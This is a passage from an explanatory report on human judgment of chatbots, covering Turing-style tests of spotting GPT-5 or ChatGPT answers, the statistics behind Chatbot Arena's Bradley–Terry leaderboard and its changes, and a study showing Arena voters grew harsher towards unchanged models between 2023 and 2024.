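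Zhao and colleagues found a smaller benefit from experience in a much larger sample. People who used chatbots more often were better at recognising GPT-5's answers, but only when asked which answer came from the AI. They had no advantage when asked which answer came from the human, although the choice was logically the same. Sensitivity across all judges was also lower with the second wording, at 0.27 compared with 0.77. Frequent users may have a clearer idea of how chatbots write than of how people write.

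### When a reliable cue stops working

A test held in Finland in May 2026 shows how such ideas can go wrong. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) predicted that Finns would catch a language model more easily than Americans had, because models have less Finnish text to learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Each judge typed a question, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2 side by side, chose the one they thought was human and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

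Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had announced beforehand that the model would pass if the judges' verdicts did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. This standard is lenient with only 36 games, because the results are compatible with correct verdicts outnumbering wrong ones by as much as 36 percentage points, a lead that a larger test might have detected.

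Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 individual rounds by what the judge had relied on. They scored each group by subtracting wrong choices from correct ones and dividing by the total, including undecided rounds. Guessing would give a score of about zero.

| What the judge relied on | Rounds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Known or supposed weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
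| Signs of being physically somewhere | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |
| Style of language | 58 | −0.35 |

Technical probing scored best, although with 24 rounds that could be luck. The poor result for style is much less likely to be chance. Half the judges had started by judging style. In 23 rounds they said colloquial Finnish had convinced them an answer was human. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

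In an example from Segersven and Henttonen, the judge asked the players what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer said, in casual Finnish with a comma missing, not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge ignored the mention of Bitcoin and chose the first answer as human because of the missing comma and the casual word forms.

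The cue failed because the model was following a prompt to write that way. Segersven and Henttonen had described the experiment to a language model and asked it to write the prompt. The result called for short replies, incomplete sentences, small hesitations and the style of someone typing quickly on a phone. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed another possible clue. Bergen had remarked in UC San Diego's account of the three-party tests that models could seem human but were less able to work out what that would take, but here a model worked it out when asked.

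Judges who have mostly seen chatbots in their default style can reasonably expect machines to write formally, but against a model with a persona prompt this rule is worse than none, because it leads them to pick the machine as the human. When people imitate members of a group they don't belong to, their language usually gives them away, and judges in such experiments have done best when they relied on it. Segersven and Henttonen found the reverse with ChatGPT. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

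Other cues have failed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that judges comparing GPT-4 with people relied heavily on length, which was a useful cue because GPT-4's answers were longer. GPT-5's answers were much closer to human length. Punctuation and typing errors were now better clues to who had written an answer, but the judges made only modest use of them.

A cue that an expert uses can stop working when a new model comes out. One of the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study caught between 87% and 100% of the machine-written articles in the first three rounds. The same expert then caught only 17% of the articles written by o1-pro, and none of those written to seem more human. Russell and colleagues say this expert had relied too much on signs of informality. The other four looked for different cues, and their detection rates barely fell.

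Judges can also overcorrect. In the 2024 test, excessive informality was already one of the most common reasons judges gave for calling a partner a machine, and they said it of real people as well as GPT-4. People who naturally type in lower case and skip commas may now find it harder to pass as human.

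## From 2023: how Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge which of two answers is better, rather than who wrote an answer, as in a Turing test. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founding paper, argues for asking the public because visitors bring their own fresh questions, which should reflect what people really use language models for. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that the site collected more than two million votes on over 150 models in its first year.

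The site calls each comparison a battle. It picks two language models, labels them Model A and Model B, and lets the visitor continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". After the vote, it reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt. Arena's *FAQ* explains that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. Votes in a separate mode, where visitors choose the models themselves, do not count either.

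LMSYS, the research organisation that first ran the site, added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, a few days after the first recorded votes. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the first leaderboard on 3 May, with LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, in first place.

Ranking models by the share of battles they won would favor models that met weak opponents, so the site needs a score that accounts for opponents' strength.

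### The Bradley–Terry formula

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, gives each competitor a single number for its strength. On the scale that Arena borrowed from chess, if one language model's rating is Δ points above another's, its expected score against that opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as a half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the higher-rated model |
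|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A 400-point gap means the higher-rated model is favored ten to one, but most gaps on a leaderboard are far smaller. In the example ranking in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of the release of its ranking code, only 18 points separate fourth place from tenth. The fourth-place model should beat the tenth-place one about 53 times in 100, a difference no single visitor would notice.

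To see how votes become ratings, suppose each pair of models among A, B and C has 100 battles, with no ties. A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 76 times. Ratings of 1100 for A, 1000 for B and 900 for C predict these results.

Real votes are rarely this consistent. Suppose A had beaten C only 64 times. The results against B still suggest that A is 200 points better than C, but their direct battles suggest 100. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the ratings that make the observed votes as probable as possible. With this formula, those ratings make each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. A won 128 battles, B won 100 and C won 72, and the ratings that match these totals are about 1067, 1000 and 933. They predict 60 wins for A over B, 60 for B over C and 68 for A over C, whereas the actual number was 64 for each pair.

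### From running Elo to a fitted ranking

LMSYS began with the Elo system used in chess, which has the same formula but updates the ratings after every battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

With K set at 4, the winner of a battle between equally rated models gains 2 points and the loser loses 2. Recent battles count for more than old ones. This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a frozen model's skill stays the same, so the order of its battles should not matter. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the same battles in reverse order changed the ratings substantially.

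LMSYS first dealt with this by shuffling the battles a thousand times and combining the results. In December 2023 it switched to fitting all the votes at once, as *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. By then it had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models. The new ranking was almost the same as the old one, but the error margins were more accurate.

After the site was renamed LMArena, it still told visitors that each vote updated the models' scores using the Elo system, although it had already stopped using that method. The site's current FAQ lists Bradley–Terry instead.

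### Newcomers and the zero point

The difference matters when a strong new model arrives. Under running Elo, every model starts with the same rating, and whatever one model gains in a battle, its opponent loses. If a newcomer climbs from 1000 to 1200, the other models have lost 200 points in total.

Adding a model to a fitted ranking need not change the existing ratings. If a model D joins the first example and beats A 64 times in 100, B 76 times and C 85 times, a rating of 1200 for D fits these results, and A, B and C stay at 1100, 1000 and 900. A's overall win rate drops from 70% to 59% because D is a harder opponent, but the formula already accounts for opponents' strength. The old ratings would shift relative to each other only if D's results did not fit the pattern, for instance if D beat A easily but kept losing to C.

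The absolute numbers can still move, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 500 points to every model's rating changes no prediction, so whoever runs the ranking has to choose a reference point. For a time, LMSYS fixed Meta's LLaMA-13B at 800 and rated every other model relative to it. Another convention sets the average of all the models at 1000. Under that rule, adding D would lower the ratings of A, B and C by 50 points each without changing the gaps between them.

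Scores from separate calculations are therefore not comparable. The December 2023 leaderboard gave GPT-4-Turbo 1217 points, and the example published with Arena-Rank gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, 1124. The two calculations used different votes and different sets of models, so the 93-point difference doesn't show which model is better. If the scores were on the same scale, the older model would be expected to win 63% of their battles.

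Researchers can compare models from different periods by fitting all the votes together, because models that stayed on the site for a long time link the early battles to the late ones. Chen and colleagues did this and found that the models in the battles of May 2023 had an average rating of 823, compared with 1067 in August 2024. This is good evidence that voters preferred the newer models to the older ones, but not that they were more satisfied. Over the same period, voters grew harsher towards unchanged models.

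When all the frozen models on a leaderboard fall by the same amount, the zero point has probably changed. A new zero point can't explain why one frozen model falls relative to the others, but several other explanations remain. LMSYS faced this problem with two versions of GPT-4. The March 2023 version had a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that predicts a 57% score for the older version against the newer one. But the site had replaced the March version with the June version on 27 June, so the two had met different visitors and different opponents. LMSYS thought that either difference might explain the gap, or that people might really prefer the March version. It brought that version back and collected 1,000 new votes, some of them from direct battles between the two. The March version still did well, which makes a change in voters or opponents a less likely explanation.

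### When the assumptions fail

The formula gives each model one strength, which applies to every visitor, every prompt and every month. A company breaks this assumption when it updates a model without changing the name. LMSYS at first counted both versions of GPT-4 as one model. It separated them when it adopted the fitted ranking, because the method needs models that stay the same.

A single rating averages the tastes of whoever votes, so it can also change when the mix of voters changes, as the disagreement between younger and older Britons over Magistral Medium suggests.

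A change in the questions has the same effect. Suppose A wins 70% of its battles with B on coding prompts and 45% on all others. If a fifth of the prompts are about coding, each model wins half the battles and their ratings are equal. If coding grows to two-fifths, A wins 55% and leads by 35 points, even though neither model has improved and nobody has changed their mind about any answer. Arena publishes separate rankings for coding and other subjects, which make this shift easier to spot, but the mix of prompts within each category can still change.

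The number of battles per model can matter too. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports a study that compared four ranking methods on votes from Arena and another dataset. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and could otherwise make a new model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the counts were uneven. If the Bradley–Terry assumptions held exactly, uneven counts would mainly make some ratings less precise. But when a model's strength varies with the prompt or the opponent, the most common battles have too much influence. Arena has since given common battles less weight.

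### Ties and "both are bad"

Of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so just over a third had no winner. LMSYS's 2023 calculation counted both kinds of vote as half a win and half a loss for each model.

Two models can move closer together in the ranking just because voters become stricter about which answers are acceptable. If A wins 40 of 100 battles, B wins 24, 18 are ties, and 18 are voted "both are bad", A's score is 40 plus half of the 36 battles without a winner, or 58%. That corresponds to a lead of 56 points. If voters then become stricter, "both are bad" might rise to 34 while ties stay at 18, A's wins fall to 30, and B's fall to 18. A still wins five-eighths of the battles that have a winner, but its score falls to 56% and its lead shrinks to 42 points.

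The calculation also scores a tie between two excellent answers the same as a tie between two useless ones, with half a point for each model. If every answer on the site became worse by the same amount, the ratings could stay the same, so a buyer cannot tell from a leaderboard whether even the top model is good enough.

Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings work better without draws, the votes that name no winner. They went through three sets of Arena battles in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Skipping the updates for draws improved accuracy by about 1% in relative terms for Bradley–Terry and 3% for running Elo, even though the predictions still had to cover draws. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen battles had almost no effect, so the gain did not come from using less data. The extra draws on very easy questions, mentioned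 earlier, help to explain the gain. Draws were also 1.35 times as likely on the most objective questions, where both models can arrive at the same answer.

The treatment of ties seems to have little effect on the order of the models. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ratings without ties, the correlation with the originals was 0.999. The gaps between models could still have shrunk as in the example, because shrinking every gap by the same proportion leaves the correlation unchanged. The treatment of ties therefore matters most to someone who reads a rating gap as a measure of how much better one model is.

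### Style control

Visitors may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates this effect from the votes and takes it out of the ratings. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. If p is the chance that A wins, the calculation becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

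Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. The four features are length, headers, bold text and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, then puts the features on a common scale. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. LMSYS estimates the models' strengths and the style effects together.

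Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is longer by that much has a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even contest, equivalent to a lead of about 43 rating points. The same increase in lists is equivalent to about 5 points. The effects are hard to separate, though, because long answers tend to contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111.

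Style control changed the ranking considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from joint sixth to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from joint sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. A version of ChatGPT stayed first.

These results do not prove that voters were rewarding length that added nothing. An answer that shows the reasoning on a hard problem may be both longer and better, and style control could then underrate the model that wrote it. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials that would deliberately vary length or formatting. Style control also estimates one average preference for the whole period. If voters gradually come to prefer shorter answers, a single length coefficient will correct the early votes too little and the late ones too much, or even in the wrong direction.

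In April 2025 the site extended the method to tone and emoji, using a language model to label each chatbot's tone. According to LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The coefficients for tone were small once the calculation accounted for length and formatting, so much of that advantage may have come from other differences between the answers. The coefficient for length was 0.238, close to the earlier figure, and the one for emoji was almost zero.

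### Error margins and ranks

A score based on a limited number of votes is uncertain, so the site publishes a confidence interval around each one. Arena now also gives each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is its place when the scores are sorted. The rank spread is the range of places it could plausibly hold:

- the best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval;
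- the worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval.

In the Arena-Rank example, Grok 4's raw rank is third, but the uncertainty in the scores means it could rank anywhere from second to eighth. Its score is 1093, with an interval from 1078 to 1108. Its best rank is second because only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, which starts at 1118, lies entirely above Grok 4's. Its worst rank is eighth because seven of the other nine models listed have intervals that reach above 1078.

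The interval covers only random variation in which votes were collected. More votes make it narrower, but they do not correct for a change in voters or prompts. With enough votes, a leaderboard can show a precise difference that exists only because the prompts have changed.

LMArena released Arena-Rank as open-source code to replace an older public version that it no longer maintained. Anyone can now rerun the calculation on the site's public datasets. But the package does not include the earlier step of filtering the votes, and Arena shares only part of its voting data, so outsiders can check the calculation more easily than the choice of votes.

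### How the method has changed

Since 2025, much of the revision has concerned which votes count. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* supplies the later dates in this table.

| Date | Change to the text ranking |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | A fitted Bradley–Terry ranking replaces running Elo |
| August 2024 | LMSYS introduces style control |
| 14 July 2025 | Stronger filters for repeated prompts and for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity |
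| 23 July 2025 | A faster way to calculate intervals, and less weight for common battles |
| 17 September 2025 | A filter for voters with statistically abnormal patterns |
| 18 September 2025 | A "preliminary" label for newly released models that visitors had tested anonymously |
| 13 January 2026 | A new data pipeline applies the filters more consistently to all votes |
| 12 May 2026 | Votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles begin to count |

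The July 2025 filter for repeated prompts removed around 10% of all votes, and the filter for identity questions, such as "What is your name?", removed nearly 4%. The new weights made the intervals wider, so more models shared a rank. Arena reports that the January 2026 pipeline changed the rankings only slightly, but warns that scores based on few votes could move more.

Other leaderboards on the site sometimes use a different method. On 26 August 2025, the site made plain Bradley–Terry the default again for ranking models that search the web, because style affected votes differently there.

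The May 2026 change altered the sample of judgments more directly. Since March, the site had been turning 10% of its sessions with a single chosen model into battles between two randomly selected models. The prompts in these battles were longer, harder and more often about coding than those in the rest. Arena also found that voters favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the formula, much as style control does for length. It also planned to add the votes from March to May retrospectively, so battles from past months could still change a model's score.

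Every new vote had a winner, because Arena discarded battles that the visitor skipped. In the example with 100 battles, dropping the votes without a winner would widen A's lead from 56 points to 89. The actual effect on the leaderboard must be much smaller, since the new votes were added to a large number of old ones. Arena said only that scores might "shift slightly".

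## 2023 to 2024: voters grew harsher towards unchanged models

Arena's "both are bad" votes show whether visitors are satisfied with the answers, which its ranking does not. Chen and colleagues used these votes to test the familiar complaint that AI models get worse after release.

### Complaints that a model got worse

The AI Downside's *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026) collects a week of Reddit posts from late August. Users wrote that Perplexity had "gotten lazy" and gave shorter answers, that some providers served a "nerfed" (weakened) DeepSeek, and that Claude had become terse. The website is devoted to AI's faults, so it is weak evidence of how common such complaints are, but they appear elsewhere too. Fogarty's *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (2026) reported in November that the start-up investor Y Combinator thought AI's writing was getting worse.

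People complain when a product falls short of their expectations, which can happen because either the product or their expectations changed. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that ChatGPT itself had changed. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked such changes more closely by putting questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT at monthly and daily intervals.

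*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a similar case from the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, when several chatbots repeatedly scored the same presidential actions. The average difference between Mistral's scores on two dates grew from 0.67 to about 1.0 points as the dates moved further apart, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system.

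In all three cases the researchers repeated the same questions and compared the outputs, so users' rising expectations could not affect the result. Chen, Zheng and Zhu instead kept the product fixed and looked for a change in the judges.

### Comparing each pair with itself

The log contains 1,795,852 blind votes from 1 May 2023 to 14 August 2024. Chen and colleagues excluded 23 of its 129 models because their names, such as "gemini-pro", could refer to a changing product. They treated the other 106 as frozen because each was either a dated version that a company had published as fixed or a model with published weights. Both models were frozen in 1,260,967 of the votes, which covered 2,231 pairs.

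A plain average of these votes would mislead, because the models on the site kept changing. Suppose that in spring all votes compare the same two weak models, and voters reject both answers in 20 of 100 battles. By summer, voters reject both of this pair's answers in 25 of 100 battles, but the site has added a stronger pair, whose answers they both reject in only 15 of 100. The overall rejection rate is still 20%, although voters have become harsher towards the first pair.

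Chen and colleagues therefore compared each pair only with itself, using this regression:

BothBad = α_p + β × months + γ × x + ε

BothBad is 1 if the voter rejected both answers and 0 otherwise. Each pair p has its own baseline, α_p, which accounts for how good its two models are. Months are counted from 1 May 2023. The term x is a set of prompt features that the researchers could choose to include, γ is the effect of those features, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the monthly change in the chance that voters reject both answers from an unchanged pair. In the example, the estimate of β would come entirely from the weak pair, because the stronger pair appears in only one season.

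Votes from the same week are not independent, because a news event or a fault on the site can affect all of them. Allowing for this raised the standard error of β from 0.07 to 0.18.

### More rejections, but a steady order

For an unchanged pair of models, the chance of a "both are bad" vote rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 2.1. That chance averaged 17.1% over the whole period.

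| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, while ties hardly changed. When voters did choose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time. This share had no trend (the 95% interval for its total change over those months is −1.9 to +1.9 points), while rejections rose by about 14 points. A rising threshold could have changed this share by removing unusually one-sided battles from the count. It stayed flat, so the battles that voters stopped deciding were probably much like those they still decided.

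The models' order was less steady in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points from its May level, and from December onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. Few people voted that year, and they voted on a small set of early models, so chance may explain some of the drop. But voters may also have become worse at telling those models apart. The evidence that relative verdicts were stable is therefore good only for 2024.

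The rise in rejections is also visible without a regression. Across the fourteen pairs with enough votes in both years, the rejection rate rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the increase was about 1.5 points a month. The pairs included small open models as well as GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, two of the strongest models of 2023.

The fifteen-month trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping comparisons. Of the votes on frozen pairs, 92% came in 2024, and half went to pairs that had been on the site together for about two months or less. Rejections rose by 1.54 points a month for pairs with at least three months of votes and by 1.10 for those with at least six. The longest-lived pairs were mostly open models from 2023, so their slower rise could be due to the models or to the earlier period.

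Chen and colleagues convert their main estimate into an annual rate of about 21 points, but their month-by-month estimates show a smaller rise. Compared with May 2023, the chance of rejection for the same pairs was 6.5 points higher by December 2023 and 17.8 points higher by August 2024, fifteen months after the starting point.

Across the whole site, including new models, voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in May 2023, the first month, and 20.6% in August 2024, the last, although the average rating of the models had risen by 245 points. Chen and colleagues compare this to a treadmill, since the models improved greatly but voters were no more likely to accept their answers. The monthly share fell as low as 13.8% in between, and August 2024 had the highest share of all, so the result depends partly on which months are compared.

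The paper gives an expected score of 78% for an August 2024 model against one from May 2023, whereas the rating formula gives 80% for a gap of 245 points. The two figures differ because Chen and colleagues calculated the expected score for every possible match between a model appearance in August and one in May, then averaged the results (Appendix A). Wide gaps add little to this average because a score cannot exceed 100%. If half the matches had a gap of 95 points and half a gap of 395, the average gap would still be 245, but the expected scores would be 63% and 91%, which average 77%.

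### Prompts, servers and the website

Even with the models fixed, the rise could come from harder questions, changes in how companies ran the models, or changes to the website. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by repeating the regression with extra controls or on part of the data.

| What the test controlled for or included | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.71 |
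| Prompt language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Only easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
| Only models with published weights | 2.12 |
| Only models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes within the periods between major website updates | 2.61 |
| Changes within the periods between all website updates | 1.03 |

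The log has no prompt text, but LMSYS had used a language model to tag every prompt for features such as complexity and need for specialist knowledge. The same model applied the same written criteria throughout the period, so the tags' meaning did not change. Controlling for the tags hardly affected the trend, and rejections rose in each of the seven most common languages.

Such tags can miss many hard prompts, though. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that Llama 3 70B, which the site had been using to label prompts, labelled as hard only 49% of the prompts that at least two of four newer models had classed that way. If the tags in the earlier log were that unreliable, controlling for them would remove only part of the effect of harder questions.

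Chen and colleagues also estimated that, under a standard assumption, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. That figure depends heavily on how much of the variation in votes a full description of the prompts could explain. The recorded features explain only 2%. If the unrecorded features mattered as much as the recorded ones, the trend would drop to 0.98 points a month with a full description that could explain 10% of the variation, and would disappear with one that could explain 23%.

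The best test would use identical prompts throughout. The closest match in the log is 115,020 votes on prompts that many people had sent. The trend in those votes was 1.61, close to the main estimate, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could explain more of it than the controls suggest.

Companies can change how they run a fixed model, such as by giving it new standing instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this in the length of each model's answers. Of the 40 models they checked, only eight passed a strict test for stable length. One was the March version of GPT-4, whose answers changed in length by about 0.1% a month, while those of a January 2024 version became 4% shorter every month. The rise among the stable models was smaller than the main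 estimate, so changes in how companies ran the models may have contributed to it. However, the stable models also covered a different period and were compared with different opponents.

Voters can judge a model's answers differently even when the answers stay the same length. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. When a visitor sent a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly chose whether to show a stored answer almost at once or a new one that appeared gradually. For 265 answers that received votes in both forms, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Slower streaming had no detectable effect on the vote.

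A test based on answer length could not detect a change of this kind. The tests of the interface would detect changes in the website's own code, but not changes on a model company's servers. The tests therefore can't rule out such a change, but it is not a likely cause, since there is no evidence that Arena or the companies stopped streaming answers in 2023 or 2024.

The researchers checked for effects of the website itself using the public history of its code, which records 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them major. They estimated how much rejections shifted at each major change and compared these shifts with those at 36 ordinary dates. The shifts averaged 1.6 points in size in both cases, and the only two statistically significant ones at major changes were downward. The changes may not have gone live on the recorded dates, but rejections also rose during the periods between changes.

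On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily battles increased from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the rejection rate jumped by 8.7 points. The jump remains unexplained, but people's standards don't normally rise that much overnight, so it seems more likely that different visitors arrived. Without the last week, the trend is 1.56 points a month. That week also raised the August figures, including the 20.6% for the whole site.

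### Returning voters and newcomers

A product's ratings often fall because different people are rating it. Early buyers tend to like a product more than later ones do, and Arena's first visitors may also have been enthusiasts. If a change in who votes were the whole explanation, each person's own verdicts would stay the same.

Chen and colleagues tested this with 24,508 voters they could follow for at least a month. These voters were 6% of the total but had cast 29% of the votes on frozen pairs. Their rejections rose by 1.90 points a month compared with their own earlier votes. Among voters who had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with 11,642 votes the true value could be from about 1.0 to 3.6.

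However, the log tracks network addresses rather than people. If a lenient visitor's address passes to a harsher newcomer, the change in who is voting will look like one person changing their mind. Many addresses would have to change hands this way to produce the whole effect, but the log doesn't show how many did.

Some of the increase may come from practice on the site. In any given month, people who had voted at least ten times before were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted fewer times. Regular voters may learn to spot mistakes, or people who are hard to please may vote more often. After the researchers controlled for the number of earlier votes, returning voters' rejection rate still rose by 1.50 points a month.

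Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones, although neither group had any recorded practice. Chen and colleagues looked only at each address's first vote and found that rejections of the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023. People may have brought higher standards with them after using better AI elsewhere, but the later arrivals may also have been different kinds of people. First votes alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but together with the change among returning voters, they make it unlikely that a changing mix of voters was the only cause.

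### Why standards might rise

Chen and colleagues favour adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in 1964. In this theory, people judge something against a reference level that reflects everything similar they have experienced, so using Claude can make someone less satisfied with GPT-4.

Range-frequency theory, which Allen Parducci published in 1965, makes a related prediction for rating scales. The label people give an item depends on how far it lies between the worst and the best they have encountered, and on how many of the other items it beats. Suppose a voter has seen answers ranging in quality from 2 to 7. An answer of quality 6 is four-fifths of the way up this range, but only halfway up once the voter has seen a 10. Seeing better answers also reduces the share of answers that it beats.

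Prevalence-induced concept change is another possibility, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people dots that ranged from blue to purple. As the blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. They broadened their idea of threatening faces and unethical requests in the same way, even when the researchers had warned them about the effect or paid them to resist it. Arena voters might likewise have started to call mediocre answers bad as terrible ones became rarer. This would explain why they rejected about a fifth of battles in both May 2023 and August 2024.

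But rarity does not always affect people this way. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images for a target usually become less willing to report one when targets are rare, so they miss more of them. Nobody has tested which effect applies to people judging chatbots.

The theories all fit the main results because they all predict that returning voters will grow harsher, that newcomers will too if they have used other AI, and that choices between two visible answers will change much less. Arena's votes therefore cannot show which theory is right.

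The votes provide some evidence that seeing a strong answer does not immediately make voters harsher. The site picks the models for each battle, so voters don't choose how strong the models in their previous battle were. Chen and colleagues found that rejections were no more common after a battle with a strong model. For every additional 100 points in the rating of the previous battle's better model, rejections fell by 0.11 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. When they compared each voter with themselves, rejections fell by 0.25 points, a small but significant decrease.

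A slow-moving reference would produce a result like this. If the reference were the average of twenty answers of quality 5 and twenty of quality 7, it would be 6, and one more answer of quality 9 would raise it only to 6.07. Listeners in Cooper and Yamagishi's tests did shift their ratings within a single test, but the whole set of recordings had changed in those tests.

The null result does not prove that better AI caused the rise, because any other gradual cause would also leave the next vote unaffected. The monthly figures don't prove it either, because the average rating of models on the site rose so steadily that its correlation with the calendar was 0.99. Rejections of frozen pairs rose by 7.3 points for every 100-point increase in that rating, or about 18 points over the full 245-point increase, which is almost exactly the observed rise. But anything else that grew steadily in those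 months, such as people's reliance on chatbots for serious work, would fit about as well.

The evidence from releases of new best models is no clearer. Rejections fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, but rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared in May. To test the theory directly, Chen and colleagues propose giving some people stronger AI and others weaker AI to use, then asking everyone to rate the same saved answers. If some of those answers had known flaws, the experiment could also distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny.

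### Taste in style

Voters' taste in style could have changed even though the stronger model's share of the votes stayed level in 2024. The share combines more than a thousand pairs, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the stronger model writes the longer answer in half the battles and the shorter one in the other half. If voters start to prefer short answers, its share might fall from 70% to 65% where its answers are longer and rise from 63% to 68% where they are shorter. Its overall share would still be 66.5%.

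Two rankings can also agree closely overall but differ greatly on individual models. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA and found that answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often. When they adjusted the ratings for formatting, the new ratings had a 0.985 correlation with the old ones, but Mistral Small fell from 9th place to 33rd. A similar change in taste between 2023 and 2024 could have moved individual models a long way without much effect on the overall order.

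The best direct evidence comes from the style coefficients that the site estimates from its votes. LMArena describes them as "fairly stable" over time in its 2025 analysis. A large change in voters' average taste for length or formatting is therefore unlikely, but the coefficients don't cover other aspects of style, such as humour.

Individual preferences can also be unstable in side-by-side choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained AI models on people's responses and tested how well the models predicted their later ones. In three of the four settings tested, the predictions got worse over time for some participants.

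### Since August 2024

No other research group appears to have published a reply to the study or repeated it. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, reported the main figures but wrongly said that voters had stopped telling better answers from worse ones. Voters picked the stronger model as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start.

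Later votes exist, but nobody has used them to extend the trend. In 2025 LMArena released 140,000 conversations from 17 April to 25 July, including the prompts and answers that the earlier log lacks. About 37% of the prompts on its redesigned site counted as hard and 26% involved coding, both much higher shares than in the earlier data. A new labelling model may account for part of the increase. Researchers could use the release to study what kinds of answers people reject, but not to follow the same people over a year, because it covers only fourteen weeks and its published description lists an identifier for each session but none for returning voters.

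A model's Arena rating can fall while the model stays the same, but some people also treat falling ratings as evidence that models decline. *Community Dashboard Tracks How AI Model ELO Ratings Change After Launch* describes a chart on which models' ratings often start at a peak and drift down over the following weeks, and presents this as support for users' suspicions. A general rise in voters' standards would affect ratings only indirectly, through votes that reject both answers, which count as draws.

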